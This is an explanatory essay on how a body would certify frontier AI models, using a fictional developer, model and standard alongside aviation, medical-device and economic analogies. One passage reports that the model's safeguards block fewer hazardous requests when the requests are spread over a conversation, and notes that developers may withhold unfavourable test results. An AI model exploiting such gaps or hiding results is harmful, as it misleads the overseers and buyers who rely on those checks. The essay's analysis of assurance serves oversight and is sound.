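# Certification of advanced AI systems: what a certifying body would test, and how certification differs from standards and audits

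## How standards, audits, certificates and licences differ

Certification is a formal statement by an independent organisation that a defined thing meets requirements set in advance. Buyers rely on it for kettles, aircraft and medical devices. Governments, companies and researchers have also proposed it for advanced artificial intelligence, especially for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its scores across a wide range of capability tests are at most a year behind the best available.

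Certification is one of several tools for checking a technology. A standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods. An audit systematically examines evidence against stated criteria and ends in findings or an opinion. A certificate records a third party's decision that a defined object meets specified requirements. A licence is a government's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Many certificates come from organisations that are themselves accredited, which means they have been formally recognised as competent and impartial.

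People who work on AI use the words "standard", "audit", "certificate" and "licence" loosely, so a developer that has one of these can easily sound as if it has another. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) pointed out in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) that "audit" could mean a comparison with an existing standard or an open-ended inquiry into how a system works. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for anything wider, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

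### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Other industries settled most of the terms before anyone applied them to AI. Two international bodies, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), publish them in ISO/IEC 17000 (2020). The umbrella term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a person, an organisation or a claim. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", and for AI much of the difficulty lies in stating it. An early draft of ISO/IEC's guide for AI, *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), lists 25 candidate properties, including safety, truthfulness and controllability. The draft warns that nobody can assess a property that cannot be turned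 into a stated requirement.

Requirements do not have to be numerical. ISO/IEC DIS 17067 (2025), a draft guide to designing assessment schemes, allows requirements as general as "safe to use". Inspectors must then rely on professional judgement, and two inspectors may judge differently.

ISO/IEC 17000 also sorts assessors by their interest in the result. A first party provides the object being assessed, or is that object. A second party, such as a purchaser, has a user's interest in it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant whom a developer hires and controls still does first-party work. The standard gives regulators that protect consumers as an example of a second party, although most people would call such a regulator independent. A first party's statement that its own product conforms is called a declaration, and only a third party's statement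 is called certification.

Suppose a company called Tern has trained a frontier model called Petrel and wants a certificate for it under a standard called S-100 (all three are fictional). S-100 has three requirements. A model's safeguards, the measures that prevent harmful use, must block at least 95% of a fixed set of hazardous requests in every mode of use that the product offers. The developer must log each change to the model and repeat the safeguard test afterwards. Only named staff may access the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. These requirements apply to any model of the class, and S-100 contains no information about Petrel itself.

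The route from S-100 to a certificate runs through five functions, if one counts the decision apart from the statement that announces it:

- Selection is planning and sampling. The certifying body, the organisation that will decide on the certificate, settles which version of Petrel to examine, which requests to send it and which months of the change log to read.
- Determination is the gathering of evidence by testing, inspection, audit or some mixture of them.
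- Review and decision follow. Someone asks whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient, then concludes that it does or does not demonstrate fulfilment.
- Attestation is the issue of a statement based on that decision.
- Surveillance is the systematic repetition of assessment work after issue, so that the statement stays valid.

In ISO/IEC DIS 17067 the decision is "the defining activity of conformity assessment". Petrel's case shows why.

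Tern's auditors report two adverse findings. First, Petrel's safeguards blocked 97% of hazardous requests sent in a single message, but only 88% of those spread over a conversation. Second, the change log omits two of the eleven updates Tern made in the past six months, and the safeguard test was not repeated after either. The auditors found nothing wrong with access to the weights. The report ends with these findings because an audit determines the *extent* to which an object fulfils the requirements.

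The certifying body uses that report to decide whether to grant a certificate, following the rulebook it works under, called a scheme. ISO/IEC DIS 17067 leaves each scheme to define grades of nonconformity (minor, major, critical), the time a client has to correct each, and the sanctions if the client doesn't. Under a strict scheme, a result of 88% against a required 95% is a major nonconformity, so the body refuses the certificate, and Tern improves its filters and applies again. Under a more flexible scheme, the body might grant a certificate with a narrower scope, covering Petrel only in a document-sorting service that accepts one message at a time, on condition that Tern repairs its logging and retesting within 30 days.

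That condition does not waive the 88%. An attestation is a statement that the evidence demonstrates fulfilment. The certifying body can narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, or allow time to fix faults that the scheme counts as minor, but if it went further it would be certifying something untrue.

An expert buyer would probably prefer the audit report because it contains the 88% figure, while a hospital administrator comparing twenty suppliers would prefer the certificate. Test results apply only to the items tested, but a certificate can cover the whole object. This requires generalising from a few sample kettles to a production run, or from a few thousand prompts to everything users might type into Petrel.

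| Tool | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | What the result means | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Research, existing practice, agreement among experts | A standards organisation | A published document | Products of this kind should meet these requirements | Nothing, unless a contract or law refers to the standard |
| Audit | Criteria fixed beforehand; records, test results, interviews | An auditor, who may be a first, second or third party | A report with findings or an opinion | The object met the criteria to this extent, on this evidence | Adverse findings, which readers must decide how to use |
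| Certificate | Test and audit results, after review | A third-party certifying body | A certificate with a defined scope and period | The object meets the requirements within that scope | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal |
| Accreditation | An assessment of the certifying body, inspector or laboratory | An accreditation body, often with government authority | Recognition for particular activities | This body is competent, impartial and consistent in those activities | Others have less reason to accept the body's results |
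| Licence | An application, sometimes with a certificate attached | A government authority | A legal permission | The holder may do what the law otherwise forbids | The activity is illegal |

### How the tools connect

In a complete system, a standard supplies the criteria, tests and audits supply evidence, a certificate records the decision, accreditation confirms that the certifying body is competent, and a licence makes the result binding. Agarwal and Nene's *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025) arranges similar parts with law at the top. In this framework, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines what fairness requires, further procedures and tools specify how to measure it, and certification confirms the result. Law can therefore set the aim at the start and attach consequences at the end.

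A working group of lawyers, engineers and auditors argues in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that governments, not standards committees, have to decide what responsible AI should achieve. Without that direction, the group says, assessors "won't know what they are looking for".

Each link can exist without the next. S-100 could exist without any auditor using it. Testing can also produce useful evidence without a certificate. Brundage and colleagues describe how the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested frontier models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Some formal schemes also stop at testing or inspection.

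Specialists disagree about whether a certificate requires accreditation. Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's accreditation body DAkkS, hold in *AI Certification* that only an accredited third party may certify. The definition in ISO/IEC 17000 requires a third party but doesn't mention accreditation. In practice, an unaccredited body can issue a certificate, but readers then have to judge the body for themselves. Accreditation spares them that and lets foreign authorities accept the result without repeating the work. In AI, accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) to assess the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation does not turn a certificate into a licence, since a wholly voluntary scheme can have accredited certifying bodies.

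An audit can also be done without an established standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, so the criteria varied from one to the next. More than two thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the result may reflect a young research field more than how working auditors operate. Still, an audit without a common standard gives a certifying body little basis for a certificate. If Tern's auditors had chosen their own hazardous requests and decided for themselves what counted as "enough", the 88% would be hard to compare with any other model's score.

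CDEI interviewed experts in areas including aerospace, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and medical devices for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. AI seems to be following the same pattern. The guide to AI assessment schemes whose early draft listed those 25 properties is now numbered ISO/IEC 42007 and is still a draft. In *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), the German standards institute, DIN, gave 3 November 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, and DAkkS expects publication in late 2027. Kuch and Kirmes think that the general procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, but that the measurements are missing, such as an agreed threshold above which a model counts as robust and a reproducible way to test for it.

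### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

Buyers cannot see much of what matters about a frontier model. Developers keep details of its training, testing and safeguards confidential, sometimes because publishing them would help attackers, and interpreting those details takes expertise. They do publish test results, but Brundage and colleagues note that these rarely include the precise test conditions, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable results. Some systems are never released outside the company that built them.

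*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) divides hidden qualities by how hard they are to uncover. Credence attributes, such as bias, show up only over many observations. A single buyer will struggle to find them, but an organised third party can collect enough data. Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its system, cannot be seen from outside, however long one watches. Petrel has a fault of each kind. A patient customer could have discovered the 88%, but only someone with access to Tern's records could have found the two missing log entries.

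*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) gives economists' standard account of how hidden quality affects a market, using used cars as its example. Suppose the quality of cars, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, every car would be worth selling. If only owners can see it, then at a price *p* they sell only the cars worth less than *p* to them. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, and the average car is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. Cutting the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars then stop selling. For example, cutting it from 1 to 0.75 lowers the average car's value to a buyer from 0.75 to about 0.56. As a result, no cars are sold at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

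If buyers cannot tell how carefully an AI model was tested, developers may have less reason to spend money on safety. Suppose a rival of Tern sells a model called Gannet with the same safety claims as Petrel but half the testing. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will not pay more for Petrel, so Tern earns nothing from its extra testing. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of adverse selection in frontier AI, where careful developers have higher costs than less cautious ones that make similar claims. A certificate that Petrel can earn and Gannet cannot would give buyers a reason to prefer Petrel.

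The analogy with cars is imperfect because Akerlof's seller knows the car, whereas a frontier developer may not know everything that its own model can do. A certifying body for AI would have to discover what the model can do as well as report it, which is harder and more expensive. There are also alternatives to certificates. Akerlof lists guarantees and brand names among the institutions that counteract hidden quality, and Tern could offer to pay for any damage that Petrel causes. A certificate is also only as credible as its issuer. Akerlof makes this point about schools, which certify their pupils' talents: the "certifying establishment, however, must be credible".

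### What a licence adds

A certificate has little legal force by itself. ISO/IEC 17000 notes that a statement of conformity does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees. If the certifying body refuses Petrel and no law requires a certificate, Tern can still legally release the model, though it may lose customers or pay more for insurance. If the law forbids release without a certificate, the same refusal keeps Petrel off the market.

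Legislators can link certificates and licences in different ways. CDEI gives the example of doctors, whose certificates of completed training are part of a mandatory licensing system. Under the European Union's AI Act, some high-risk systems need assessment by a notified body (an assessor that a member state has designated), and the provider may attach the required CE mark only after a positive result. A government can also license an activity after its own review, without requiring a certificate. Or it can set up outside assessors under another name, such as the "independent verification organisations" in California's SB 813.

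The word "licence" can be confusing because the certification trade uses it in more than one sense. ISO/IEC DIS 17067 lists "licences" and "permissions" among the forms a statement of conformity can take, and it also uses "licence" for the contract that lets a client display a certification mark. A company with a licence in either sense may have no permission from any government.

Hidden quality is a weaker argument for licences than for certificates, because a certificate gives buyers information while a licence takes away some of their choices. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that a minimum quality standard does not always improve a market with a lemons problem, so the problem alone cannot justify such standards or occupational licensing. A stronger argument for licensing frontier models is that many of the people a misused model could harm never bought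 it. If Gannet's customers know that its safeguards are weak but don't mind as long as the damage falls on somebody else, a licence might change their behaviour but a certificate would not.

### Three common confusions

A test measures one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether the result is good enough, so developers' test scores are not certification, though they are often mistaken for it. Kuch and Kirmes also distinguish the tests developers use to build a system from those needed for conformity assessment. A developer can use any test that helps improve its model, but a certifying body needs one that gives comparable results across many models, which usually requires a standard. In their scheme, inspection and testing apply to parts such as a dataset or a model, an audit applies to the organisation, and certification applies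 to the AI system with all its components.

People can hold certificates as well as products, and the two kinds are also easily confused. CDEI has discussed certifying the professionals and firms that assess AI, so that clients can recognise competent ones. That may be a good idea, because a competent auditor is more likely to test Petrel over a whole conversation and find that its safeguards stop 88% of the requests that come in stages. But the auditor's certificate is evidence about the auditor, not about Petrel. Even if every engineer at Tern passed an examination in AI safety, Petrel's safeguards would still miss the other 12%.

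Companies also describe themselves as "following" or "aligned with" a standard, and readers take this to mean "certified". Tern could meet every requirement of S-100 without ever applying for a certificate. If it published a statement that Petrel conforms, that would be a declaration, which Cihon and colleagues call self-certification. They point out the conflict of interest, though audits and legal liability can reduce it. A certifying body can also pass a model that fails the requirements or reject one that meets them. Cihon and colleagues treat both errors as a separation of the symbol (the certificate) from the substance (whether the model conforms). If the auditors had tested Petrel with only single messages, Tern would have an unrestricted certificate today, even though Petrel's safeguards would be no better.

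## What a certificate for an AI system would state

A certificate is usually a page or two long. In July 2026 EY CertifyPoint (2026), a Dutch certifying body, reissued a typical one to Google for the quality management system of its cloud business. It lists a certificate number, the holder, the standard (ISO 9001:2015), an expiry date of 10 June 2027 and a commitment to surveillance audits until then. The scope, on the second page, covers software development, deployment and customer support for enterprise customers of two product lines. In the small print, EY CertifyPoint disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" and does not give permission to label products.

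A full certificate for an AI system would need to identify the system and its exact version, the requirements it met, the intended use, the conditions under which the claim holds, the evidence, the dates of issue and expiry, and the issuer. Google's certificate contains little evidence. It records that the examination followed the general rules for certifying management systems but gives no results.

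Developers change AI systems often, so "Petrel" without a version would be too vague. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, describes a Swiss certification scheme with more than 230 objectives and treats tracking model and data versions as essential. For the conditions, the paper borrows the car industry's concept of an "operational design domain", the circumstances in which a system's designers intend it to work safely. For a system that uses a camera, these include lighting, lens flare and electronic noise in the sensor. For a language model, they might include the languages users write in, the length of a conversation and the tools the model can operate.

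### Design, factory and aircraft

The object, meaning the thing being certified, is the easiest field to get wrong. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues three certificates as an aircraft goes from design to operation, and each certifies a different thing.

An aircraft type certificate covers a design. *49 U.S.C. § 44704* requires the FAA to issue one when it finds that an aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the minimum standards. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the certificate includes the drawings, the operating limitations and the list of applicable rules. The applicant supplies test reports and calculations. For most aircraft, the applicant must also complete at least 150 hours of flight tests for reliability, or 300 if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft.

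In aviation, a production certificate certifies that a factory can reproduce an approved design. The manufacturer needs a written quality system for controlling design data and suppliers, flight-testing each aircraft it assembles, and collecting reports of failures in service. It also needs a procedure for "quality escapes", which are products that leave the factory but don't match the design. A record attached to the certificate lists every model the factory may make.

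An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. The FAA must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation, and the certificate stays valid only while maintenance follows the rules. The law firm Shackelford describes a helicopter that arrived in the United States in 2004. A mechanic inspected it and an FAA designee issued its certificate, but the FAA later suspended the certificate, alleging that the helicopter did not meet the statutory conditions. Approval of the design was no defence because the complaint concerned that one helicopter.

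Whether a certificate can be transferred depends on what it certifies. A company can sell or license its type certificate, and an airworthiness certificate passes to the buyer with the aircraft. But a company can't transfer its production certificate, presumably because a new owner might run the factory differently.

### What corresponds to each in AI

The closest match to an aircraft design is a set of trained weights. The training recipe is a less close match because two training runs from the same recipe can produce models that behave differently, so a certificate for the recipe would not establish how either model behaves. A certificate can identify weights exactly with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anything in the file changes. Weights can also be copied almost without error, which removes much of the problem that production certificates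 address. But a certificate for weights would depend more heavily on tests than one for an aircraft design, because engineers can calculate the strength of a wing from drawings and material data, while nobody can reliably calculate from Petrel's weights how it will respond to a hazardous request.

The factory corresponds to the development and release process, though the match is looser. A certified aircraft factory makes duplicates of a design that the FAA has already approved. An AI developer's process also produces new models, so certifying the process would require predicting the quality of designs that don't exist yet. Part of the process resembles factory work, such as putting the right version on the servers with the right filters switched on. Tern's two missing log entries are a fault in this part. If either unlogged update had weakened the filters, the result would have been a quality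 escape.

A single aircraft corresponds to a deployment, meaning the weights together with their filters, tools, instructions and users. Petrel has the same weights whether it is sorting documents or has access to a company's bank account, but it could do harm in very different ways. A deployment's safety depends partly on the customer, who might connect new tools or set several copies of the model to work together, just as an aircraft's condition depends partly on its owner's maintenance. The FAA can certify aircraft one at a time, but a popular model could have many thousands of deployments, so certifying bodies would probably have to certify classes of deployment and inspect only the riskiest ones individually.

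### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The AI certificates that large developers hold today are closest to production certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, which IEC (2023) describes as the first standard of its kind, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. Its main clauses cover areas such as leadership, planning, operation and performance evaluation. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits them into 159 audit questions. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, auditors typically spend a day or two checking that the policies and documents are ready, then one to three weeks interviewing staff, observing processes and collecting evidence.

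ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for a model. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls, and Manimbo's *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) says that it does not regulate AI outputs. Manimbo works for Schellman, a company that issues these certificates. If Tern decided that blocking 85% of hazardous requests was enough, recorded its reasons, measured 88% and reviewed the target every year, it could probably earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while failing S-100, which requires 95%. By contrast, the FAA must approve an aircraft design before anyone can hold a production certificate for it.

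Several frontier developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, with different scopes. Anthropic (2025) announced one in January 2025, issued by Schellman, for "our AI management system". An Anthropic help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, lists the certificate with other credentials and directs users of consumer products elsewhere. Microsoft (2025) announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat. Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit without findings (Patil, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*). OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists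 standards for information security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001.

Google Cloud describes its products as "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant", which can be misread as a finding about the products. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* state more exactly that the certificate covers "the AWS AI management process over a specified scope of services" and that customers do not become certified by using those services.

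The holder also chooses the scope. In Schellman's experience, organisations generally build it around the services they sell, because customers are usually the ones asking for the certificate. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate that doesn't cover its most capable model, if only its own researchers use that model. A scope can also include other companies' models. A-LIGN (2025) certified Automation Anywhere, a software company, for a management system that supports products using its own models and models it accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The scope identifies those models by the service that supplies them, with no version numbers. That is reasonable for a certificate about how a company manages models, but a certificate about what the models do would need to specify the versions.

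Readers of any of these certificates also have to trust the issuer. The standard for issuers, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) and adds to the general rules for certifying management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, the length of audits, surveillance, suspension and the form of the certificate. AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft received their first certificates before it was published, so the issuers gained accreditation before the AI-specific rules were final.

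ISO/IEC 42006 allows a body that certifies products to use a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, so that it does not have to repeat the same checks. A certificate for Tern would still be a finding about its management, not about Petrel.

### Certifying a moment or a process

Specialists disagree about whether frontier AI certificates should cover models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body. Developers would submit frontier models to it up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) thought such a body could be reasonable, but advised it to certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of "snapshots" (one benchmark result for one model at one time).

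Benchmark scores are a weak basis for a certificate because benchmarks saturate, so that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Testers also often leave out the uncertainty in their results. And a certificate for a single moment no longer holds if the system changes before anyone measures it again. Tern made eleven updates to Petrel in six months, about one every two and a half weeks, so a certificate for one version could be out of date before the certifying body had finished its review. A certificate for Tern's process would remain valid through the updates, and it could require Tern to keep testing.

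Good procedures can still produce a dangerous model. Tern designed its procedures around what earlier models could do, so if Petrel has a new ability, Tern's staff could follow every step correctly and never look for it.

Surve and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They point out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. They also built a synthetic audit of a company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles, in which 89.9% of the items conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming items reached their "High-assurance" category. Under alternative definitions the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Since the company is imaginary and the category is their own, these figures illustrate how an item can conform to the standard without reaching high assurance, but don't measure how often that happens in real companies.

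One real case is an October 2023 accident involving a Cruise robotaxi. Another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. It had not adequately tracked the pedestrian's position, and remote staff could not intervene in time. A test of that scenario might have exposed the fault, however good Cruise's procedures looked on paper. But investigators also found deficiencies in the company's communication and incident reporting, so supporters of process certification could cite the same accident.

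Much of the disagreement depends on how well the results for one version predict the behaviour of the next. If most updates to Petrel are small, a certifying body could test one version thoroughly and rely on Tern's process for the rest. The FAA similarly lets the holder of a production certificate obtain airworthiness certificates without further proof, while keeping its right to inspect. But if an update can add a dangerous ability, the new version needs its own tests. A process certificate without a model certificate would be like a production certificate for an aircraft whose design nobody had approved.

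Nguyen and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against long-lasting model certificates than against short ones. They still want independent evaluators to test models, as long as the new body admits that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. Aviation uses a provisional type certificate in roughly this situation. It lasts 12 or 24 months, depending on its class, and the holder cannot transfer it. For the 12-month class, the manufacturer must already hold a full type certificate for another aircraft in the same category.

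### A sample certificate

A certificate for Petrel could combine a claim about one version with checks on Tern's process. Suppose a certifying body called Skerry (also fictional) takes the more flexible option and grants the narrower certificate, which covers only the document-sorting service.

| Field | Entry | A reader may infer | A reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Petrel with its filters, in Tern's document-sorting service | Skerry assessed the model and filters together | Petrel is safe in other products or without the filters |
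| Version | Petrel 2.3, with the hash of its weights; filter set 14 | Tern, or an inspector with access, can check that the service runs the assessed version | Petrel 2.4 behaves the same way |
| Requirements | S-100: safeguards and access to weights, met; change log, minor nonconformity, correction due 31 December 2026 | The service met two requirements, and the log has a known fault | Skerry looked for dangers that S-100 omits |
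| Intended use | Sorting business documents | Skerry assessed the service for this job | Petrel sorts documents accurately, since S-100 has no requirement for accuracy |
| Conditions | One message per task; one copy of Petrel; no outside tools | The claim holds only within these limits | Petrel would pass, or fail, outside them |
| Evidence | 4,000 hazardous requests in single messages, 97% blocked; six months of change logs; records of access to the weights | 120 hazardous requests got through | A determined attacker would succeed only 3% of the time |
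| Dates | Issued 1 December 2026; expires 31 May 2027 | Skerry stood by the claim on the day of issue | The certificate is still valid today, since Skerry may have suspended it |
| Issuer | Skerry, accredited to certify under S-100 | An accreditation body found Skerry competent and impartial for this work | Skerry made the right decision, or a government permitted the release |

A careful buyer should probably read the conditions first. Skerry limited the certificate to single messages because of the 88% result in conversations. Every entry is accurate, but a buyer can't tell whether Petrel failed in conversations or nobody tested it there. A scheme could require the issuer to give a reason for each limit. Tern might well object, because the certificate would then reveal the weakness to attackers as well as customers.

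## How the pass mark is set

S-100 sets its pass mark for safeguards at 95%, but it could have used 85%, 99.9% or a different kind of pass mark. Regulators and companies have mostly defined "safe enough" in four ways: a maximum probability of harm, a balance of benefits over risks, equivalence to a product already on the market, or a level of ability beyond which a product needs stronger safeguards.

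### A maximum probability for each severity

The American rule for the systems of large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, allows a failure to be more likely if its effects are milder. The rule states its main limits in words. For example, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the total operational life of all aircraft of that type. The numerical limits come from an advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to comply.

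| Severity | Typical effects | Most that the rule allows | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; discomfort | Probable: may happen one or more times in each aircraft's life | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | Remote: unlikely on any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them | 1 in 100,000 |
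| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: may happen a few times across all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. The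 FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service.

Meeting the number is not enough to pass. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also rejects a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Under a similar rule for Petrel, Tern would need a second safeguard even if its first filter were very good, and would have to show that the same trick doesn't defeat both.

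Some researchers want numerical limits for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers set these limits by pairing a described scenario with a maximum probability. Its example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example illustrates the format, and 10% would be a very loose limit by aviation's standards. The paper found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a limit. Developers instead set one implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and outsiders can't tell what it is.

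A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still found that most frontier developers used capability thresholds instead of probabilities. It contrasts this with the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the usual principle is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

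Researchers have made more progress on estimating AI risks than on setting limits for them. One method that Ziosi and colleagues describe splits a cyberattack into steps, uses test scores and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step, and combines the results. Its developers have applied it to nine cyberattack scenarios. But an estimate doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on a risk tolerance for AI, and that the technology's promoters have used arms-race logic instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes intolerable-risk thresholds as an emerging area, even though 16 developers signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

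Copying aviation's number would be a mistake, partly because AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour. If Petrel answered a billion messages a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion messages would allow one every day. Borrowing the nuclear figure of 1 in 10,000 per year for the whole service would mean a limit of about 3 in 10 quadrillion per message. Even that average would mislead, because a few determined attackers would account for most of the danger and would change their methods when one failed. The Concorde calculation also started from an accident record, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes. (Whether tests could ever confirm such small probabilities is a separate problem.)

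For emergency exits and similar equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of probability calculations. So many factors can lead to an evacuation that the FAA couldn't define scenarios for calculating how likely the equipment's failure conditions are. Misuse of a frontier model, like an evacuation and unlike a hydraulic leak, probably has too many possible causes for a certifying body to calculate how likely it is.

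### Benefits weighed against risks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets no maximum probability of harm for the riskiest medical devices, such as replacement heart valves. To get the premarket approval these devices need, manufacturers must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Federal regulations (21 CFR 860.7) treat a device as safe when its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, for its intended use and with adequate directions and warnings. Suppose implanting a new valve kills 2 patients in 100, and 50 of the same 100 would die without it. The FDA could approve the valve, but it would presumably reject a cosmetic implant that killed 2 in 100.

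This approach allows for the fact that useful things can be dangerous, but it depends heavily on a defined use, and a general-purpose model has thousands. It also works best when the same person receives the benefit and bears the risk. A heart patient can weigh the two and decline the operation, but many of the people a misused model could harm are not its customers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under high uncertainty and for harms that nobody can quantify, and frontier AI involves both.

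Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a version of this test. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models and must explain whether it believes their benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, whereas the FDA makes it for a heart valve. A certifying body could take over the decision, but a private company like Skerry would have little authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for cheaper software. It would have a stronger claim to judge a narrow product such as Tern's document-sorting service, whose benefits can at least be listed.

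### Comparison with an accepted product

Most medical devices that need FDA review go through a cheaper route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This usually requires no new clinical trial, so modest improvements reach patients sooner.

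The weakness is that the predicate may itself have reached the market through 510(k), as may its own predicate, and so on back to devices sold before the law changed in 1976. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". Small increases in the failure rate can also build up along the chain. If each generation of a device fails 5% more often than the last, and reviewers can't detect a difference that small, the tenth successor fails 63% more often than the original even though every device passed its comparison.

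The ASR, a metal hip made by DePuy, shows how long a chain of equivalence claims can be. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR's claims through dozens of earlier devices to metal hips sold before 1976, which surgeons had since stopped using.

Frontier developers use the same reasoning when they judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. This is reasonable because refusing Petrel a certificate protects nobody if an attacker can already get the same help from a search engine or from Gannet. European transport regulation has a similar principle, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

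But Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers choose very different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. Suppose Tern releases a model slightly more dangerous than Gannet, and Gannet's developer then releases one slightly more dangerous than Tern's. Each company can truthfully say that it added only a little risk, but after several rounds the industry is selling models that nobody would have approved at the start.

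A fixed baseline prevents most of this drift. One of OpenAI's thresholds compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and one of Anthropic's refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A tenth model is then compared with the same baseline as the first. Under Meta's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, the test is instead how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If Gannet already enables the scenario, Tern could argue that Petrel doesn't uniquely enable it.

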